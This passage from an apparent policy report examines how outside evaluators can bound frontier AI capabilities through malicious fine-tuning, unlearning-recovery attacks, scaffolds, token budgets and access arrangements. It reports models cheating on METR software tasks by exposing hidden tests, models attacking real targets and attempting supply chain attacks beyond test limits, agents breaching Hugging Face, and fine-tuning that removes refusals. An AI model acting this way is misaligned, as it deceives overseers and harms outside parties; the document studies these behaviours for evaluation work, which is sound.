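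Hiding a model's size is easier. Nikolić does not claim that the method works against a developer who trains a model to forget famous texts, and the Claude estimates show that frequent refusals can unintentionally make a model look smaller. A host could make its model look larger by connecting it to a search engine, so that it could answer questions about facts it had never stored.

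## Training open-weight models to find their ceiling

An evaluator with a model's weights can run the model on its own machines, so the host cannot falsify the outputs or probabilities. The evaluator can also train the model on any data, as far as its budget allows, and see how good the model becomes. If the model still fails at a task after this training, the failure is the strongest evidence any level of access can give for an upper bound on the model's ability. Several research teams have trained open-weight models this way, usually to learn what criminals could do with a model after its release.

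### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion parameters. Beforehand, a team at the company trained copies of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars of computing power who could not build such a model from scratch.

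OpenAI's researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general science questions. For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while answering questions from public and in-house collections. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them, because it lagged furthest behind human experts on this task. For computer attacks, they gave gpt-oss a terminal and a web browser and trained it on 264 hacking puzzles. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

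The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged below the "High" threshold in its safety policy. A model reaches that threshold in biology if, for example, it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the training made a large difference on some tests. The released model scored zero on long questions about making biological weapons because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the approximate expert score of 20%. The trained version still scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that task. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four tests of its own, and the trained version did about as well as o3 on average.

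The training barely improved the model's performance in computer attacks. Its score on professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and ended three points below o3's. No model completed an attack in any of the five simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and the browser helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues also trained it on a stronger model's successful attempts and had it choose the best of several next steps, but no method gained more than four points.

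The model looks close to its ceiling, but the way it failed makes that less certain. It misjudged time limits, made badly formatted tool calls and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Better software around the model might fix some of these faults, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was simple. Their training data also included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might give an intruder away on a live network, but a state searching open-source code for flaws could easily make them.

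OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the biology tests as designed to probe the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but says that the hacking scores "likely represent lower bounds on model capability". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the testers were looking for the ceiling and the best score they could get may fall below it.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They had the weights of all three but lacked the capacity to repeat the fine-tuning on each. They say their results therefore underestimate the models' worst-case capabilities. A state that wanted an upper bound for every important foreign model would face the same problem on a larger scale.

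### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in a low result. It therefore showed its methods to SecureBio, METR and Daniel Kang, an outside expert. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. One recommendation from METR led it to train the model on the protocols with inserted errors.

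METR (2025) describes how narrow its review was. It could recommend only steps that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. It was under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had it remove one reference to an earlier draft before publication. When METR asked what result would have counted as High, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them. METR could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had tried, but not how close the model had come to the High threshold.

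OpenAI did not ask METR whether someone with more resources than the imagined attacker could get further. A foreign evaluator most needs to answer that question, because it is concerned with what a state could do.

### How quickly suppressed knowledge returns

Developers can try to make a model lose dangerous knowledge through further training, which researchers call unlearning. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works. The researchers used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology from Meta's Llama 3 8B, saved eight versions for each method and added one from earlier research, for 65 models in all. They then tried to get the knowledge back with eleven attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the weights or activations.

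The table shows some of these models' accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%. The last column shows ratings of their long answers to general questions.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Long answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Circuit-breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
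| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

An evaluator who could only send prompts to the circuit-broken model would conclude that it had almost no knowledge of the subject. An evaluator with the weights could fine-tune it nearly back to its original score. Fine-tuning took no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Only TAR resisted the fine-tuning, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model had trouble producing fluent text.

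Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering could predict a model's response to prompt attacks the evaluator had not thought of. They fine-tuned each model in two ways, and the better result matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then tried prompt attacks kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what people can get out of a model by prompting it, but not a guaranteed maximum.

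Results from different attacks also tended to rise and fall together, and three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation. An evaluator may therefore need only a small, varied set of attacks. But all of this evidence comes from versions of one small model, and mostly from quiz questions about biology.

The estimate is also cautious only for people limited to prompts, such as a company's customers, because the host state's engineers can fine-tune the model too.

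### Models that never learned the material

Unlearning, like a password lock, leaves the knowledge in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what happens if a model never acquires that knowledge. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had removed documents about hazardous biology. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

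They then tried to teach the models the missing material with two passes over 24,453 biology papers, about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps. This took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one, and withstood more than ten times as much training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards.

O'Brien and colleagues also took more care than most to separate knowledge from guessing. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. Some of the recovery in the table above may also be better guessing rather than regained knowledge.

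A password-locked model can recover its hidden abilities after a single training example. Slow improvement over thousands of steps suggests that the model is learning something new. A network built to resist fine-tuning could also improve slowly, so the evaluator should try several kinds of training before deciding that the model lacks the knowledge.

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still be harmful if the prompt supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well, and combining this with fine-tuning defeated every defence they tested. They describe their attacks as giving only a lower bound on the worst the models could do. A host's engineers may also still have the documents they filtered out and could train the model on them, while a foreign evaluator would have to collect its own. According to O'Brien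 and colleagues, the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

A host's statement that it filtered its data is weak evidence without details. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that most leading developers do at least basic filtering. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without such cuts to its biology data.

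Developers may soon be able to make models much harder to teach. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered data with steps that pushed the model away from medical knowledge. To bring the resulting one-billion-parameter model level with an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as they would have needed after filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) discusses methods that confine chosen knowledge to certain parameters, which the developer can then delete. Such methods would make an upper bound on the finished model's capabilities more secure. The evaluator would still learn little about the host's other models, or about any copy the host had kept with those parameters intact.

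### What the weights add to a fine-tuning service

A fine-tuning service is enough to recover many of the abilities that researchers have hidden in models. Holding the weights adds four things.

An evaluator who has a model's weights can choose any training objective, whereas a fine-tuning service may only train the model to imitate examples. Wallace and colleagues, for example, improved gpt-oss's biology scores with reinforcement learning in an environment they had built. Several of Che and colleagues' attacks altered activations or deleted weights instead of training the model. A service that only accepts training examples does not allow such attacks.

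An evaluator with the weights is limited by its own money, hardware and skill, not by the host. Without the weights, the host might cap the size of a training job on its service or the number of attempts at a test, and the evaluator could not tell whether more would have helped. The evaluator's own limits can still be severe. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b to fit on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor, but a model with a trillion parameters needs many more. OpenAI also looked for the model's ceiling with its own advanced training methods, which few governments could match.

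The evaluator can also work in secret. An intelligence agency could train the model on unpublished exploits that it would not send to a rival's fine-tuning service, and no host would learn which abilities worried the evaluating state.

Finally, the evaluator can test the same model again years later, because a host that shuts down its service cannot recall a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside evaluators need stable access to a model to repeat their tests, even after newer versions have replaced it. Since new scaffolds have raised the scores of old models considerably, a later test may find abilities that the original one missed.

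### An upper bound with a budget and a date

Even after unrestricted training, testers can conclude only that nobody with a given budget, given data and the methods of a given date is likely to get more out of the model than they did. For gpt-oss, this would mean that in August 2025, a team with a few million dollars and OpenAI's training methods would probably not have made it much better than o3 at the tests OpenAI used.

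The evaluator has to state that effort precisely, or nobody can tell which actors the bound covers. Standard tests would help. *TamperBench* (2026) collects many tampering attacks in one toolkit and measures how harmful a model becomes and how much general ability it keeps. If two states ran the same attacks on their own copies of a model, they could compare results without revealing their secret methods.

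Che and colleagues suggest following the engineering practice of testing a system under more stress than it will face in use. To put an upper bound on what criminals could do with a model, a government might spend ten times what the criminals could afford. Outspending a rival state on its own model is much harder, so an upper bound on what that state's engineers could achieve depends partly on the evaluator's estimate of their skill and resources, which the evaluator cannot learn from the weights.

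For Kimi K3, an evaluator with the weights could train the model on older V8 flaws, rewarding it for each grade of attack it reached, and then run ExploitBench again. If the model still scored zero after millions of dollars of training, an official could reasonably conclude that most groups with a similar budget would also fail. The official should date that conclusion and repeat the test whenever training methods or scaffolds improve substantially.

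## The same model tested with different tools and budgets

An evaluator who holds a model's weights can train it as far as money allows, but the host state's staff also run it inside a scaffold, or harness, which controls its memory and the tools it can use. They also set limits on tokens and attempts. Several organisations have tested one model under different conditions, and its score sometimes changed a great deal with the same weights.

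### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing it, and it scores better if it needs few actions compared with human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

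The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The table gives the score and total cost at each setting for how much the model reasons.

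| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

Astra did much better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also cost less to run with the adapter at every setting.

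OpenAI had already identified the likely cause in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI was testing, had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize itself ran both tests of Astra and also found a large gap.

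An evaluator with the weights could easily fix this problem, because the model generates its reasoning as text on the evaluator's own machine. But the evaluator would first have to realise that the model had learned to rely on its earlier reasoning, which is hard to see from the weights. OpenAI mentions that a generic harness had previously produced misleadingly low scores on a public benchmark, so testers can make this mistake without meaning to understate a model's abilities.

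TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any developer can use the features in the adapter. A foreign evaluator who used OpenAI's public service with those features on would have learned more about Astra than one who ran a copy of the weights in a generic harness. A host could also keep its best harness for its own staff. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level, which suggests that outsiders can sometimes close the gap without the developer's help.

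### Earlier gains made after training

Researchers had measured such improvements years before. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected published results on tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. To compare these improvements, they calculated a compute-equivalent gain, C′/C, where C is the computing power used to train the model and C′ is the amount needed to reach the improved score by training alone.

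Most of the techniques were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a 20-fold increase. For example, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine beat GPT-3 on tests of maths and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. In another method, a second model rated 100 candidate solutions to a maths problem, and the highest-rated one was submitted. This was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute, but it made each answer about 200 times as expensive.

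These techniques typically cost less than 1% of the original training run. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. They note that a tool usually helps with a few kinds of task, while more training helps with most. The models they studied are long out of date, so their numbers can't be used to adjust the results of a test of Kimi K3. Their work does show that people other than a model's developers can improve it, including after an evaluator has finished testing it.

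### Larger token budgets

A token budget limits how much a model can read and write in one attempt. AISI has normally allowed 2.5 million tokens for each task in its suite of self-contained hacking puzzles so that it can compare models over time. It accepts that this limit understates what the models can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit. The model solved the sixth less reliably, but succeeded on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

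AISI also measures the effect as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the 80% time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's May 2026 description of the suite takes an expert 12 hours.

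The horizon depends on the budget because longer tasks take more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed for a task with the time a human would need, and found that a task ten times as long takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A tight budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, which takes an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have seen every one of them fail.

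Larger token budgets are not expensive for a single task, but the expense adds up when an evaluator runs many tasks several times each. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

Extra tokens help much more on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased the average score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, by about 12 percentage points, although the test used only 12 problems. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, a budget hundreds of times the usual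 one added 0.3 points. AISI suggests that more tokens help most in areas such as hacking, where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones. One recent model's time horizon on AISI's puzzles rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the larger budget. An evaluator who sets the budget at the point where last year's models stopped improving may badly underestimate this year's models.

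### Repeated attempts

Someone who uses a model can also run it again. With a success rate of p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. At AISI's average of $10 a run, those attempts would cost about $500. An official who concludes from the 5% success rate that the model usually can't do the task would underestimate what someone with $500 could do with it.

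Making many attempts only works if the user can recognise a success, as with a browser exploit. A person with 50 recipes for a chemical may not know which one is right. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raised its success rate by 25 percentage points when the testers said whether each answer was correct and by 9 when they did not. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a user, because a task counted as solved if any submission was right, whether or not a user could have picked it out.

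The formula also needs the success rate on one particular task. A score of 5% on a benchmark could mean that the model solves each task one time in twenty, or that it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, in which case repeated attempts would not raise the score.

A recent test with unsolved maths problems shows a mixture of the two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, chose 68 problems posed or made popular by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each had one attempt per problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none.

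Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups, and the total rose to five solved problems. The cost increased from about $20,000 for the original run to over $220,000 in total. Astra solved one of the five problems in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and each of the remaining two in one of three. The 172 attempts on 56 other problems produced no solutions. Repeated attempts mattered for the three problems that Astra solved only some of the time, since a single try at a problem it solves a third of the time will usually fail.

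The 172 failures on the 56 problems are weaker evidence than they sound, because Epoch AI tried each problem only two to five times. Three failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 63%. To show that a model cannot do a particular task, a tester has to try that task many times, and failures on other tasks do not count.

A $300 spending limit alone kept one of Astra's results out of its official score. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, the harness used the wrong price for Astra, so the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572. In that run, Astra disproved a conjecture Erdős posed in 1931, at a cost of $405. Epoch AI applied the limit afterwards and did not count the result. With a $550 limit, the official score would have been three problems instead of two.

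The tools mattered less here than in ARC-AGI-3. The agent could hand work to copies of itself and search 476,000 maths papers, but Adamczewski and Bloom report that neither feature had improved accuracy on another set of open conjectures. Keeping the model's reasoning removed a serious handicap in ARC-AGI-3, and the maths agent may not have had a comparable one. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a more elaborate scaffold will raise the score.

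Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. That count mixes different models, budgets and methods, and Epoch AI had complained in September that AI companies disclose little about how they get their best maths results. A foreign evaluator's estimate of OpenAI's abilities from the $300 test would have been far too low two months later, and the evaluator could not have told whether a better model or a better method was responsible.

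An evaluator can also spend a fixed budget on one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten shorter runs that had the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the short runs raised the share of questions solved from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, they raised it only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse with them. Evaluators should therefore try both.

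### Deciding which successes count

Testers can also disagree about the same attempts. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

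| Treatment of the attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, which is unknown, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

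METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. A foreign evaluator who distrusted those scores would have had only the trend as evidence.

The cheating attempts are also evidence about what the model can do. A state worried about cyberattacks would want to know that a model can find and exploit a flaw in its test environment, even if the attempt doesn't measure its skill at ordinary programming. An evaluator should therefore publish the number of cheating attempts and what the model did in them, along with the estimate under each rule. Otherwise, two states could read the same transcripts and reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20.

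### Matching the host's scaffold and budget

An upper bound on what a rival state can do with a model has to account for the scaffold and budget its own staff would use, and access to the weights provides neither. The evaluating state must either find out what those staff use or build an equally good scaffold and test with an equally large budget.

The scaffold is probably harder to find out than the budget. A developer may supply some instructions, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness, but a state has little reason to describe the tools its own hackers use. An evaluator can study the developer's public products and copy published methods. Epoch AI similarly hopes to copy techniques behind recent AI discoveries in its tests of other unsolved maths problems. Neither approach would reveal a tool the host had never shown anyone.

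The budget is easier to estimate, because a state that can train a leading model can afford large budgets for a few important tasks. If Kimi K3 cost as much to run as the most expensive run in AISI's cyber tests, ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench would cost about $25,000. An evaluating state could easily pay that, but it would have more trouble matching a host that used billions of tokens on each attempt, roughly what AISI expects a task to need if it takes a person a week.

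### Capability as a curve over budget

Since no single budget is the right one, McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report capability over a range of budgets. For each run, the evaluator records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The height of the curve at t tokens is then

S(t) = (runs that succeeded within t tokens) / (all runs)

One set of long runs also gives the result for every smaller budget, although a model that is told its remaining budget may work differently under a smaller one. The evaluator should also report the cost in money. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a preprint on security agents, does this by comparing models at fixed cost levels. A host that owns its chips may pay much less per token than an outsider.

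The end of the curve shows whether the evaluator stopped too soon. McFadyen and colleagues estimate its slope there from y, the score at the limit and at half the limit:

slope = (y(limit) − y(limit/2)) / log10(2)

If a model solves 28% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, the slope is about 6.6 points for each tenfold increase in budget. In one analysis, a slope below one point counts as close to flat. By this standard, all ten models examined on AISI's hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens, so each score was only a lower bound on what the model could solve with a larger budget.

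An evaluator might extend a rising curve to budgets that nobody has tested. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. Its example is a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. If that trend continued, the model would reach 50% at about 650 million tokens. But the curve has to flatten before it reaches 100%, and nobody knows where that will happen for a given model. AISI is still working on methods to forecast the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones.

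A flat curve does not prove that the model has reached its limit either. The curves on HealthBench were flat, but splitting the same budget into ten runs raised the share of questions on which a model passed from 50% to 78%. A better scaffold might also raise a flat curve, just as the adapter raised Astra's scores at every level of reasoning. An evaluator who reports a curve therefore has to name the scaffold and should ideally draw a second curve with a different one.

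When a model never succeeds, as with Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, its success curve stays at zero at every budget, so the evaluator can plot partial progress instead. ExploitBench grades each attack by how far it gets, and AISI counts completed steps on The Last Ones. If Kimi K3's average grade were still rising when the tokens ran out, an official should expect a host with more money to get further. If the grade had levelled off well before the token limit in more than one scaffold, the zero success rate would be much better evidence that the model cannot write the exploits.

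## What outside evaluators have been given and what they concluded

Developers usually set an outside evaluator's token budget, tools and deadline as conditions of access. Even the UK's AISI, a foreign evaluator when it tests American models, works under voluntary agreements with the companies, as OpenAI explains in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. How much these evaluators could conclude has depended on the conditions of their access.

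### Short tests before a release

In 2025, Anthropic gave AISI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Apollo found low rates of deception, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo could not rule out that it had behaved better for that reason. That was a fair conclusion given the time available, and with longer access Apollo might have built scenarios that the model did not recognise as tests.

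METR had more information when it reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It could read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about how it had trained and tested the model. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, copying itself or sabotaging AI companies.

The model's reasoning helped METR see whether it was holding back on purpose. OpenAI's answers covered what METR could not observe, such as whether training had made the reasoning misleading about the model's behaviour, so METR's conclusion depends on those answers being true. A domestic evaluator can reasonably accept them from a company that would face lawsuits and bad publicity for lying. A rival state has much less reason to accept them, and without them the same tests would support a weaker conclusion.

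In 2026, AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that gets past the model's safeguards on any request. OpenAI changed the model after the test, and said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not run the tests needed to check the final version. AISI made no claim that this version was secure.

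### British tests with the safeguards off

US companies have let AISI switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests and answers. This is still black-box access, but of a kind the public doesn't get.

In a 2026 exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, to compare a new network with an existing one. It gave the models live internet access because a human attacker would have it. OpenAI describes the task as breaking into three connected simulated environments and retrieving a final flag, a piece of text that proves success. The prompt listed the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems that were out of bounds.

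Some of the models attacked real targets anyway. AISI counted 19 such actions, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project and the creation of fake online identities, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models.

These actions prove that the models sometimes go beyond the limits of a test. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, because several of the 19 may have come from the same run. AISI was unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, so it did not claim that they had knowingly attacked anyone. A foreign evaluator who asks for the same conditions should expect the host to raise this incident, since the next real target could be in the host's country.

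AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, again with the classifiers off. TNW reported that Astra completed an unrequested software supply chain attack against targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had looked better behaved than Sol in OpenAI's own tests, which simulated more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

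Both results can be right, because OpenAI measured behaviour during ordinary programming and AISI measured it during a hacking exercise, where a more capable model has more opportunity to overstep. Neither rate would apply to a third setting. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative much beyond the settings tested. AISI's result is still useful to an evaluating state, because OpenAI's test alone would have led a reader to expect Astra to be the safer model everywhere.

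The commercial evaluator Irregular also tested Astra before the public had access. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a suite of tasks against current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Success on these tasks is stronger evidence of real-world ability than success on The Last Ones, whose designers built in a path for the attacker. Irregular reports a sharp increase in capability based on what Astra managed to do, but its tests do not show where the model's limit lies.

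### Reviews from inside a company

During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigate on its premises. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days at first and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

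About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the analysis agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. More access would not have solved this, because even an evaluator who can see everything needs enough people and time to understand it.

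METR had more time for its next review, which covered how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic showed it data on training and computing power, as well as benchmark scores of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to AI use, again with a lot of uncertainty.

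METR seems to have weighed its evidence carefully. Company staff had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because staff had put little thought into them and because an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. It also warned that its measure covers only tasks that are easy to check, which could make the improvement look larger than it is.

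A reader outside Anthropic can check much less of this than METR could. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details would show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement, in which he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

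The redactions would matter less to an evaluating state, because its officials could see their own team's unredacted findings. But a host state would want to prevent that. Anthropic was willing to show METR the evidence because METR had agreed not to pass it on, whereas a rival's inspectors work for the government that the host least wants to inform.

Anthropic showed METR a private version of its August 2026 Risk Report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low for the models that existed on 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to disagree on that point, since querying a model doesn't reveal how fast the company's research is going.

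### Rivals testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's public models, looking for problems such as flattery, help with misuse, and attempts to undermine oversight. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. This gave each company slightly more access than a paying customer would get, but nothing that would help it build a model.

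Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were, overall, as well aligned as its own models or better, but it saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when it tested them for misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's but did less well against jailbreaks. The Claude 4 models did especially well on some scheming tests and especially badly on others.

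Black-box access is enough for these comparisons of behaviour on particular tests. The claim "aligned as well or better" goes somewhat beyond them, because each company had designed its tests while working on its own models, and the tests may have suited one side's models better. The results were also already out of date when published, because both companies had released newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The claims that these were better came from the companies that made them. Rival states could copy the arrangement fairly easily, but they would learn only about models the other side had already released.

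Two sets of tests between the United States and China took place without this kind of bargain. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute backed by the Chinese government, tested leading Chinese and American models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in July 2025. It had to reach the closed American models through their public services. It sorted the results by "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which mark a level of risk it considers intolerable.

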